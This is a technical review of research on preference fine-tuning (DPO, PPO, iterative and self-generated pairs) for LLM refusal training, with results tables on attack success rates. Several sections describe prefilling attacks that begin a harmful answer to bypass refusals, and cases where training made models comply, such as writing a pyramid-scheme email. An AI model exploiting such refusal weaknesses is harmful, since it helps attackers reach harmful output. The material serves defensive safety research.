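Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied when on-policy sampling is worthwhile. When they rewarded a model for writing the shortest possible responses, which the reference model rarely did, PPO learned faster and reached better results with fresher samples. When they rewarded responses of average length, which the reference model already wrote often, the freshness of the samples made little difference. Fresh samples helped even more when the researchers skewed the preference data away from what the reference model would write.

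This pattern suggests that on-policy sampling helps more with some parts of refusal than others. When a model already refuses 99 percent of ordinary harmful requests, refusing them resembles the average-length task, where the best responses are common and on-policy sampling adds little. Stopping partway through a harmful answer resembles the short-response task, because good continuations are rare. On-policy sampling should help most there, but only if some samples start from a partly written harmful answer.

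Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran a more tightly controlled comparison. They used the same loss for online and offline training, a relative of DPO called IPO, and used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judgement. At equal KL divergence from the SFT model, online training generally won more comparisons on all four datasets. Its peak win rate was also higher on each. The difference in peaks was smaller on Anthropic's harmlessness data, the dataset closest to refusal training, than on summarisation or helpfulness.

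They then tested coverage directly by saving every response from an online run, shuffling the order and using the result as an offline dataset. This dataset had the same coverage as the online run, but on most tasks it was hardly better than the original offline data. Light shuffling didn't hurt performance, but heavier shuffling reduced it considerably.

This result can be reconciled with the coverage explanation, because online samples in Song and colleagues' theorem also show where the current policy has moved, and responses saved from another run in random order can't do that. Tang and colleagues also found cases where coverage explained more. Shuffled data did about as well as online training when they trained only on the better response in each pair, and the gap narrowed on two of three tasks as models grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. Their main experiments used the smaller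 size, so it is uncertain how much sampling order matters for current models.

To test whether the quality of offline responses mattered, they also trained offline on pairs written by the finished online policy. These pairs were much better than the original data, but training on them barely improved on the SFT model. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better, so in this experiment closeness to the starting model mattered more than quality. This supports using self-generated data, even if developers sample it only once.

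### When offline data did better

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (ICLR 2026) complicates the case for on-policy data. The researchers trained five models with DPO for two rounds, using either a fixed public dataset or the model's own responses in each round. The same preference model labelled both kinds of data. The table shows the percentage-point change in each round in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness. Each cell gives the offline result on the left and the on-policy result on the right.

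| Model | Win rate before training | First round | Second round, after offline data | Second round, after on-policy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | +3.1 / +9.5 | +0.1 / +12.8 | +2.3 / +10.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | +12.7 / +5.6 | +3.0 / +12.5 | +8.5 / +5.5 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | +0.2 / −1.6 | +0.5 / −1.1 | +1.5 / +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | +1.8 / −0.6 | +2.0 / +0.4 | +2.2 / +0.9 |
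| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | −0.5 / −0.8 | +1.2 / +0.7 | +1.8 / +1.2 |

On-policy data was about three times as effective as offline data for Llama 3 in the first round, but less than half as effective for Zephyr. After a round of training on offline data, Zephyr gained far more from its own responses. For the three weakest models, offline data worked better in every round.

The researchers explain this with two stages of alignment. In the preference injection stage, a model rarely writes good responses and learns more from a diverse offline dataset. In the later preference fine-tuning stage, it benefits more from high-quality responses, which it can increasingly write itself. To identify the stage, the researchers have the preference model compare the model's responses with those in the offline dataset. If the offline responses win more often, they place the model in the first stage. This test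 gave the wrong answer for Zephyr after a round of training on on-policy data. The preference model favoured Zephyr's own responses, but offline data produced the larger gain.

They also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama 3, which were better but less diverse than those in the public dataset. After a first round on offline data, a second round on the Llama 3 responses raised the win rate by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more of the public data and 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses. Better responses from another model therefore gave much of the gain that on-policy data did. This is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' finding that high-quality offline pairs barely helped, though the models, data and measures differed.

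None of these win rates measures safety, but the stages suggest an order for refusal training. If a model refuses only 1 percent of harmful requests, most batches of its own responses will contain no refusal to mark as preferred. It probably needs refusals from another source first, and *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* suggests that on-policy data would become more useful later. A model that rarely switches to refusing after a response has begun harmfully may still be in the first stage for that skill, even if it refuses very well in ordinary cases.

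### Why a good average can hide a weak continuation

The objective $J$ averages over responses that the policy writes from the start. A prefilling test measures what the policy does after an opening it would rarely write. Whether the theorems apply to such a test depends on whether the policy reaches the best possible $J$ or only comes close.

A policy with the best possible $J$ would be safe after a prefix too. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy is the reference policy multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. The same formula holds for the continuations of any prefix. Suppose a safe ending has a reward of 1, a harmful one has a reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The formula then multiplies the odds of a safe ending by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the reference model ended safely 5 percent of the time after some prefix, the best policy would do so 99.9 percent of the time.

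The theorems guarantee only that $J$ is close to its maximum. If a policy opens harmfully once in 1,000 responses, improving its behaviour after that opening would raise $J$ by less than 0.001. Training could therefore get within 0.01 of the maximum without improving those continuations, and a prefilling test would still expose the weakness.

Developers can apply the theorems to compromised prefixes by treating each prompt and its prefix as a new prompt, which changes $\rho$. If one training prompt in five carries such a prefix, a policy that completes 95 percent of those prefixes loses about 0.19 in average reward compared with one that always turns back, so a policy can't reach a high average without learning to turn back. However, the guarantee still averages over the inserted prefixes, and an attacker can search for the one that works best.

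### How often sampling finds a harmful answer

A policy with such a weakness will rarely generate the samples needed to correct it. If a model complies with harmful requests 1 percent of the time and writes eight responses per prompt, $1-0.99^8$, or about 7.7 percent, of prompts will have at least one harmful response. At a compliance rate of 0.1 percent, the share falls to the 0.8 percent calculated earlier. When all eight responses are refusals, a judge that scores only safety has no basis for preferring one over another.

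Responses that open harmfully and then turn back are rarer still. Suppose the model writes 80,000 responses to 10,000 prompts. If 0.1 percent of the responses open harmfully, and the model turns back in 5 percent of those, there are 80 harmful openings and only 4 examples of turning back. These figures assume that every prompt is equally risky. But a few difficult prompts probably account for much of the compliance, and developers could find more harmful openings by sampling those prompts more often.

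When developers insert a compromised prefix, every response starts at the weak point. If the model has a 5 percent chance of turning back, eight continuations per prompt will include at least one example of turning back for about 34 percent of prompts, and on-policy training can reinforce those examples. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the share is only 0.8 percent. Inserting prefixes therefore doesn't help much if the model almost never turns back. It might first need some offline examples of turning back, in line with the two-stage account.

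### Learning from the states that a policy visits

Robotics researchers met a similar problem in imitation learning, where a system learns by copying an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, analyse training data that contains only situations the expert encountered. A learner that copies an expert driver may drift towards the edge of the road, where the expert never went, and make further mistakes because it has no examples from there. If it errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the expert's situations, its expected number of extra mistakes over $T$ steps can grow as $T^2\epsilon$.

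Their method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), lets the learner act and records the situations, or states, it reaches. The expert supplies the correct action for each one. DAgger adds these examples to all the earlier ones, retrains the learner and repeats. If the learner's error is $\epsilon$ in the states it visits itself, its extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $T=100$, $\epsilon=0.001$ and $u=1$, this bound is 0.1, compared with 10 for $T^2\epsilon$.

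In a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Hand-written refusals resemble the expert's demonstrations because they contain no states from the middle of a harmful answer. On-policy training resembles DAgger in that it includes the model's own mistakes, but it usually provides one score for the whole response, while DAgger provides a correct action at every step. DAgger also keeps old states, which strictly on-policy training discards. For example, if a model begins 30 percent of its responses harmfully early in training, DAgger's growing dataset would still contain those openings after the model stopped producing them.

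DAgger's guarantee applies to the distribution of states that the learner itself produces. An attacker who prefills the start of an answer can put the model in a state it would almost never reach on its own. A learner can fail every time from such a state and still have a tiny average error. The guarantee would extend to these states only if training started some rollouts from them, using openings an attacker would choose.

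The theory therefore predicts that plain on-policy sampling will improve refusals of ordinary harmful prompts more than refusals after a compromised prefix, unless developers deliberately train on such prefixes. An experiment with reinforcement learning from compromised reasoning bears on this prediction. A network could do better than predicted if what it learns from ordinary prompts carries over to later tokens, but none of these theorems measures how much carries over. They also don't show whether a model learns more from its own continuations of a compromised prefix than from offline examples that begin with the same prefix.

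## Do preference pairs from the model's own outputs make it safer?

Wang, Chen and colleagues found in *More is Less* (2025) that six open models gave fewer harmful answers after DPO on pairs they had written themselves than after DPO on pairs from any of six other sources. The models, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, had seven or eight billion parameters. The researchers first trained each model with SFT on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 from SafeRLHF, a dataset in which people compared answers to risky prompts. They then built preference pairs for 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts in seven ways and trained a fresh copy of every model on each version.

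In three of the seven recipes, the model's own answer is always the rejected one. Depending on the recipe, the chosen answer is the one people preferred in the dataset, one from GPT-4o, or one from a larger open model. In three others, a reward model picks the best and worst answers from a pool. The pool contains answers from the trained model alone, from the six small models, or from those six plus GPT-4o and four larger models. The last recipe uses the dataset's original human-labelled pairs, in which other models wrote both answers.

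Wang and colleagues tested each model on the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, with averages calculated from the six results.

| Source of the pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Average |
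|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preferred answer over the model's own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 56.5 |
| Larger model's answer over the model's own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o's answer over the model's own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 53.8 |
| Best and worst from six small models | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28.3 |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 25.7 |
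| Best and worst from all eleven models | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22.2 |
| Best and worst of the model's own answers | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14.3 |

The gap between the last row and the first three is at least 29 percentage points on every model, far more than chance would produce with 100 prompts. The self-generated pairs' lead over the pools of models is less certain. The difference between 27 and 30 percent on Qwen2 means little, as do the two-point differences on the Mistral models. The self-generated pairs came first on all six models, which is better evidence than any single gap, although all six results come from the same 100 prompts.

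The lead of self-generated pairs over the eleven-model pool, the largest, also depends on how ASR is measured. Wang and colleagues also measured it by searching for stock refusal phrases. By that count, the eleven-model pool had a lower ASR than the self-generated pairs on five models and tied on the sixth. The two measures can differ widely. For Mistral v0.3 trained on its own answers, ASR was 68 percent by phrase search and 3 percent by GPT-4o's grading. GPT-4o's average grade for that model was 1.3, so it evidently rated most of the answers harmless even though they contained no stock refusal. Its average grades were better for self-generated pairs on all six models, but on Mistral v0.3 the lead over the eleven-model pool was only 0.02.

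The requests Wang and colleagues describe are plain harmful instructions, with no disguise and no prefilled start to the answer, although they call this a jailbreaking test. They report no prefilling test or harmful fine-tuning in the main experiments or the appendices. They also sampled the model's answers once and never refreshed them, so the last row shows only the effect of self-generated data.

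For each model, the recipes' average scores on five general benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning were within two points of each other. However, Wang and colleagues trained the models for those tests on pairs built from general prompts instead of the safety pairs, so the scores don't show whether training on the safety pairs hurts general performance. They also didn't test for over-refusal, which safety training can increase substantially. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO raised the rate of safe answers on StrongREJECT from 94.0 to 94.9 percent, while accuracy on an over-refusal test fell from 91.8 to 80.7 percent.

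### The source of the answers and the source of the labels

The recipes differ in how they label responses as well as in the responses themselves. When GPT-4o's answer is automatically the chosen one, nobody checks whether the model's own answer was just as safe. With self-generated pairs, a reward model scores every answer before one is chosen. Wang and colleagues describe versions of the GPT-4o and larger-model recipes in which a reward model picks the chosen answer, but their full table of safety results omits these versions. We therefore can't tell from the first three rows how much of the damage came from using other models' answers and how much from the crude labelling rule.

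Among the three recipes whose pairs were labelled by a reward model, training on self-generated pairs still gave the lowest ASR, as graded by GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training works better the closer the data is to what the model would write. The results from the two pools don't fit this conclusion well, because the larger pool gave the lower average ASR even though the trained model was one of its eleven contributors, compared with one of six in the smaller pool. Closeness may matter, but the stronger models' answers apparently also helped once a reward model had selected them.

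Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, gives another reason to suspect that the labels matter. Using controlled experiments, Zhang found that a key factor in why iterative DPO usually beats offline DPO is the separate preference model that iterative methods use. An offline method that first trains such a model and then passes its judgements to the policy performed about as well as iterative DPO, with about 42 percent less training time. The experiments tested chat and other general tasks, so the finding may not apply to refusals.

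Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that Wang and colleagues used, and it judged 82.2 percent of the human-preferred answers unsafe. The label in that dataset marks the safer of two answers, and often both are harmful. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators on 93 percent of a separate sample of responses and mostly erred by missing harm, so it probably didn't overstate the share of unsafe answers.

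This could explain why the same human-preferred answers gave an average ASR of 25.7 percent in their original pairs and 56.5 percent when paired with the model's own answers. In an original pair, the rejected answer is usually the more harmful one, so the pair still favours the safer answer. The model's own answer might be a refusal, especially after SFT on safety data, and the new pair would then teach the model to prefer a harmful answer to a refusal. The GPT-4o recipe had an almost equally high ASR, but bad chosen answers are a less likely explanation there because GPT-4o presumably declined most of the harmful prompts.

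The comparison also conflicts with Pan and colleagues' view that the quality of the chosen answers matters most. When they kept the chosen answers fixed and varied the rejected ones, results on general tasks changed little. But on Wang and colleagues' safety test, replacing only the rejected answers more than doubled the average ASR.

Human-written answers caused the opposite problem, too much refusing, in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a small language model. Its developers tried two kinds of chosen refusals for safety pairs. Some came from a curated human-written collection, and the model wrote the others itself after a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) told it to refuse. The model assigned very low probability to the human refusals. Training on them made it refuse too often and lose other abilities, while training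 on its own refusals did neither. The developers don't give figures for the comparison. In both experiments, the model's own wording worked better, but the SafeRLHF answers led to too little refusing and the curated refusals to too much, so the content of the chosen answer also matters.

### How a low loss can leave refusals untaught

Wang and colleagues compared the training loss for two kinds of preference pairs to explain the poor results with other models' answers. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers and the model wrote the rejected ones, the DPO loss fell to near zero within the first few steps. With self-generated pairs, it stayed relatively high and declined slowly. They conclude that the model learned to tell GPT-4o's style from its own, which was enough to rank nearly every pair correctly, and learned little about safety.

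Under the DPO formula, a small change in the model is enough for this to happen. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and both answers are 100 tokens long. If the policy makes each token of the chosen answer 28 percent more likely and each token of the rejected one 22 percent less likely, the log-ratios reach about +25 and −25. The margin is then 0.1 × 50 = 5, and the loss is about 0.007. The weight on further updates from this pair also falls to about 0.007, from 0.5 at the start. A slight preference for GPT-4o's phrasing, repeated over a hundred tokens, would therefore remove most of the training signal before the model had learned which requests to refuse.

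A theorem by Pan and colleagues helps separate this explanation from a simpler one. Assuming that chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently, they show that the policy with the lowest possible DPO loss satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of the chosen and rejected answers. If the reference model wrote the rejected answers and $\beta$ is 1, then $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and the best policy simply reproduces the chosen answers. With GPT-4o as their author, it would answer harmful requests as GPT-4o does. Wang and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1, which makes the best policy favour typical GPT-4o answers even more strongly. The high ASR therefore suggests that training stopped far from the best policy, as it would if the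 updates had shrunk too early.

Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to label each answer as chosen or rejected, to measure how easily a model could tell the two apart. The classifier separated them almost perfectly when the chosen answers came from GPT-4o, but its scores overlapped much more when the pairs were self-generated. When they plotted the classifier's loss against the ASR for all six models and the various recipes, the ASR was high at a very low loss, lowest at a moderate loss, and higher again at a high loss. They suggest that pairs with almost no visible difference provide too weak a safety signal.

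Wang and colleagues give no correlation coefficient, and an ordinary one would be a poor summary of a curve that falls and then rises. They identified the moderate range, which they call a "sweet spot", after seeing the results and didn't test it on new data. To choose a recipe from the plot, a developer would first need to know where that range lies for a given model. The recipes also differ in who wrote the answers, how safe the answers were and who labelled them, any of which could affect both the classifier and the ASR.

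Wang and colleagues tried three ways to remove the suspected cue from the recipe with human-preferred answers, which had an ASR of 51 percent. Matching the average length of preferred and rejected answers gave an ASR of 49 percent, removing stray formatting gave 60 percent, and keeping only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt gave 53 percent. With 100 prompts, none of these is clearly different from 51 percent. The style explanation remains plausible, but nobody has identified the feature that the models learned. A stronger test would have the trained model paraphrase GPT-4o's refusals, which would keep their content and remove most of the difference in style.

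### What further rounds added

An older experiment includes the refreshed samples that Wang and colleagues left out. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF with offline DPO, iterative DPO and PPO. The preferred answer in each pair was the safer one, or the more helpful one if both were safe. Evaluation models from the SafeRLHF project, which were not used in training, scored the results. Helpfulness in the table is relative to Beaver, the SafeRLHF project's own model, so a negative number means less helpful than Beaver.

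| Training | Safe answers (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6 | −2.62 |
| Offline DPO from that model | 55.4 | −4.19 |
| Offline DPO after extra SFT on safe answers | 71.8 | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs in which both answers are unsafe | 80.8 | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs in which both are safe | 95.8 | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7 | −3.22 |
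| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 99.7 | −3.27 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 99.9 | −3.26 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9 | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5 | +1.69 |
| PPO after extra SFT on safe answers | 99.6 | +4.47 |

In the first round of iterative DPO, the model that had received the extra SFT wrote new answers and a learned reward model labelled them. Training on this self-generated data gave 86.7 percent safe answers, compared with 71.8 percent for the dataset's own pairs. A second round with fresh answers raised the rate to 99.7 percent. Filtering out the dataset pairs in which both answers had the same safety label also raised offline DPO to 95.8 percent, without new answers. On the original Llama 7B, the rates were 93.1 percent for offline DPO, 100 percent for iterative DPO and 98.6 percent for PPO.

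Fresh answers may not account for all of the second round's gain, because each round also added training and replaced the reference model with the latest policy. Kumar and colleagues tested Curri-DPO, which updates the reference model in the same way but keeps the data fixed. It divides the pairs into three levels of difficulty and trains on each level in turn, with the same total number of steps as standard DPO. In a prefilling test, its ASR was 5 to 17 points lower than standard DPO's on three models. Training in stages can therefore help without new samples, so experiments on refreshed data should include an offline comparison that updates its reference model just as often.

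Iterative DPO also matched PPO's safety rate but was much less helpful, ending with a helpfulness score of −2.96 compared with PPO's +1.69. Part of its safety gain could come from answers that are harmless because they offer very little. Xu and colleagues don't report an over-refusal rate that would settle this. Both methods also score above 99 percent on safety, so these scores can barely show which one is more robust.

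### Self-generated pairs in current models

Some developers now sample safety pairs from the model they are training. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes this method for a family of models from a Japanese project. After SFT, the developers sampled four answers per prompt from each model and used another model, gpt-oss-120b, to grade their safety from 1 to 5. They kept a pair only if the better answer scored above 3 and at least one point higher than the other, so four refusals with equal scores gave no pair. They also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to stop the model from learning length instead of safety.

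*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) collected safe and unsafe answers from five open models and picked one of each per prompt at random. Wang and colleagues warn against what looks like the same practice, but their warning may apply less here. The paper describes the data as support for training reward models, which may benefit from seeing many styles. Any of the five models could also supply either side of a pair, so a model's style alone would be a weaker clue to the label than when GPT-4o always supplies the chosen answer.

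Self-generated pairs can also fail to make a model safer. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, tried DPO three times on Brazilian-Portuguese models with 1.7 billion parameters that usually complied with harmful requests. Two attempts used pairs from other sources and didn't make the models safer. In the third, the model wrote both the refusals and the harmful answers. After the second run of that attempt, it ordered nearly every training pair correctly but refused none of 16 new harmful requests. With so few requests, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 19 percent.

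The training figures show how this can happen. For the self-generated pairs, $\beta$ was 0.1, the average reward of the chosen answers was 0.85, and their average margin over the rejected answers was 1.03. Dividing the rewards by $\beta$ gives a log-ratio of 8.5 for the refusals and −1.8 for the harmful answers. Training therefore made a typical refusal about 4,900 times as likely and a typical harmful answer about a sixth as likely. But if a refusal is 50 tokens long and the gain is spread evenly, each token becomes only about 19 percent more likely. If the first word of a refusal had a probability of 0.1 percent before training, it would rise to about 0.12 percent, and the model would still comply.

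Menezes and colleagues used SFT to train the next version of the model directly on examples of refusals, mixed with harmless requests and general data. It then refused 97.2 percent of 218 new harmful requests. A model that almost never refuses may need such examples before preference pairs can help, as the two-stage account of alignment would predict. Even if a model already refuses well, training it on its own refusals can make it refuse less.

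### Offline DPO under prefilling

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to compare offline and iterative DPO on a jailbreak or prefilling test with everything else held equal. The closest evidence covers only offline DPO. Kumar and colleagues took three models whose refusals other developers had removed and trained them on about 7,400 fixed preference pairs, after filtering out pairs whose chosen answer was unsafe or whose rejected answer was safe. The table gives the ASR in percent, and the ordinary rate is an average over three sets of harmful requests.

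| Model | Prefilled, before DPO | Prefilled, after standard DPO | Ordinary requests, after standard DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 88.2 | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.8 | 60.0 | 38.1 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 82.0 | 34.2 | 10.3 |

Clean offline pairs therefore gave the models some resistance to prefilling, though supplying the start of a harmful answer still worked far more often than asking directly. The judge read the prefix together with the continuation, which may have inflated the prefilled rates. Kumar and colleagues' own staged method reduced the prefilled rates further, to 29.1, 23.5 and 15.3 percent. The experiment does not show whether refreshed pairs would lower these rates further.

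## How can training on its own refusals make a model refuse less?

DPO can lower its loss while making even the chosen responses less likely, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability goes to other responses, which is benign if they are rewordings of the same refusal. Razin and colleagues call the displacement catastrophic if the probability goes to answers with the opposite meaning, such as compliance with a harmful request. They found that catastrophic displacement can happen when both responses in a pair are refusals, and a model that already refuses well will write many such pairs.

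### A three-token example

A language model turns the prompt and the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state. Each token also has a list of numbers, its token vector. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. Suppose a model has only three tokens, No, Never and Yes, and its hidden state after some question is (−1, 5). The first entry of each token vector roughly separates agreement from disagreement, and the second separates No from the other two.

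| Token | Vector | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 0.4) | 3.0 | 0.81 | 1.64 | 0.64 |
| Never | (−1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 0.18 | −1.5 | 0.03 |
| Yes | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.34 |

Suppose a preference pair has No as the chosen response and Never as the rejected one. The gap between them widens fastest when the hidden state moves in the direction of the No vector minus the Never vector, which is (0.5, 0.4). Moving the hidden state by four times this difference takes it to (1, 6.6) and gives the values in the "after" columns.

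The move lowers the DPO loss from 0.69 to 0.61, with $\beta$ at 0.1, because No goes from 4.5 times as likely as Never to 23 times as likely. But No itself becomes less likely, and Yes rises from about 1 percent to 34 percent. Never lies further towards disagreement than No does, so moving away from Never also means moving towards Yes. A quarter of the way through the move, the probability of No has risen to 84 percent, and it falls only as Yes catches up.

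The example changes only the hidden state, while real training also changes the token vectors. Razin and colleagues prove that if only the token vectors change, a one-token chosen response never loses probability. In the example, training the vectors at the same rate would outweigh the effect of the hidden state, so the arithmetic shows how displacement can happen but not how often it does.

To see whether this happens in real networks, Razin and colleagues trained three models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they taught OLMo-1B to prefer No to Never, the probability of No fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01. After five updates, the probability of Yes had risen by 0.40 on average. The shift to Yes was temporary, and by the 25th update most of the probability had moved to "no" with a space in front. When they taught Llama-3-8B to prefer Yes to No, the probability of Yes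 fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it moved to other spellings of yes. When the pair was Sure over Yes, some of the probability moved to Maybe, No and Never. The preferred answer could thus lose a lot of probability harmlessly when the two answers had opposite meanings, but some of it went to wrong answers when their meanings were similar.

### A score for similar responses

For one-token responses, Razin and colleagues show that the tokens that gain most are those whose vectors align best with the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors. For longer responses, the fall in the chosen response also depends on how closely the hidden states along the two responses align. Their formula multiplies each alignment by a coefficient, and more than 69 percent of these coefficients were positive on average. Setting them all to one gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score,

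$$\text{CHES}_x(y^+,y^-)=\Big\langle \sum_{k} h_{x,y^+_{<k}},\ \sum_{k'} h_{x,y^-_{<k'}}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_{k} h_{x,y^+_{<k}}\Big\|^2,$$

where $y^+$ is the chosen response, $y^-$ the rejected one, and $h_{x,y_{<k}}$ the hidden state just before the $k$-th token of $y$. A higher score means more similar responses and predicts more displacement.

Suppose the hidden states of the chosen response add up to (2, 1). If those of the rejected response add up to (2, 0.5), the score is 4.5 − 5 = −0.5. If they add up to (−1, 2), the score is 0 − 5 = −5, so this pair should be safer to train on. Length distorts the score. If the first rejected response were twice as long with the same average hidden state, its hidden states would add up to (4, 1) and the score would be +4. Razin and colleagues therefore also define a length-normalised version, which uses averages instead of sums.

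The theory treats hidden states as if training could adjust each one freely, and it describes only the immediate direction of change. The score still worked well in practice. Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 general preference pairs with different CHES scores. Sets with higher scores produced larger falls in the chosen responses' log-probability, while the chosen responses became more likely in the lowest-scoring sets. Neither the number of edits separating the two responses nor a comparison of only their last hidden states predicted displacement.

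### What happened to the refusals

For their refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues used two released chat models that already refused most harmful requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and about 370 of the prompts were used for training. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals were always preferred to non-refusals. When both answers were of the same type, a general-purpose reward model chose the preferred one. For more than 70 percent of prompts, both answers were refusals.

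After one pass of DPO over these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell similarly on prompts held out from training. In one example, Llama had given two short refusals when asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. DPO trained it to prefer one refusal to the other, and afterwards it wrote the email. The training did not include helpfulness as a goal, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the fall.

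Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the tie-breaking reward model was not the cause either. Razin and colleagues also trained only on pairs of two refusals and, separately, only on pairs of two non-refusals. Refusal rates dropped in both cases, as they had with the full dataset. Stock refusals may add to the problem, because nearly the same sentence can be chosen for one prompt and rejected for another. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that updates from one pair also changed the probability of similar responses in other pairs, and suggests this as a possible cause of displacement.

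Razin and colleagues tried two remedies. The first adds an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards raising the chosen response's probability. The second keeps only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Most of these pairs contain one refusal and one non-refusal. For comparison, they also trained on human-labelled pairs from a mix of other models, in which a refusal was always chosen over a non-refusal. The table shows the average change in the chosen response's log-probability.

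| Training data | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-generated pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| The same pairs, with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| The 5 percent with the lowest CHES scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |
| Human-labelled pairs from other models | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Filtering gave better refusal rates even though the chosen refusals still lost much of their probability. Much of that probability presumably went to other refusals, since the rejected answers now mostly complied. A fall in the chosen responses' probability is therefore weak evidence by itself that training has gone wrong. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) similarly argues that when a preference covers many aspects of an answer, learning it through DPO may require spreading probability away from the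 responses the model favoured before, so the chosen responses can lose probability even when training is working.

The filtered set contained only about 18 pairs, and Razin and colleagues don't describe a control with 18 random pairs. Training on so little data might by itself have prevented the collapse, although it would not explain why refusals rose. Keeping up to 15 percent of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

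Filtering also has a cost when the discarded pairs are useful. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) applied CHES filtering to general preference data for Llama-3-8B. Keeping 90 percent of the pairs gave scores of 8.1 and 13.9 on its two measures of alignment, while keeping 50 percent gave 6.2 and 11.9. Some newer methods keep the similar pairs and change how the model learns from them:

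- Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a number slightly below 1, so that the loss pushes it down less. The chosen response keeps more probability, at the cost of a smaller margin. On a general dataset, the gradients of the two responses pointed in broadly the same direction for 71.4 percent of pairs, which explains why pushing one down often drags the other with it.
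- Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, don't apply a DPO-style loss to similar pairs at all. They make small random changes to the model and check whether each change makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Combining these yes-or-no results gives the direction of the next update.

Both methods improved general answer quality more than existing training methods did, but those results don't show whether either would have preserved the model's refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

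### Why self-generated pairs did well elsewhere

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, training on self-generated pairs gave the lowest attack success rate of any data source. This seems to conflict with the finding that training on its own refusals can make a model refuse less, but the two experiments differ in nearly every respect.

| | Razin and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Released chat models that refused 74 to 81 percent of the training prompts | Base models after SFT on general and safety data |
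| Pairs | Two samples per prompt | Best and worst of several samples |
| Labels | Refusal beats non-refusal, and a general reward model breaks ties | A reward model's highest and lowest scores |
| Training | About 370 pairs, one pass, higher learning rate | 10,000 pairs, three passes, lower learning rate |
| Measure | Refusal rate | Share of answers with the worst harm grade |
| Comparison | Before and after DPO | Between data sources, after DPO |

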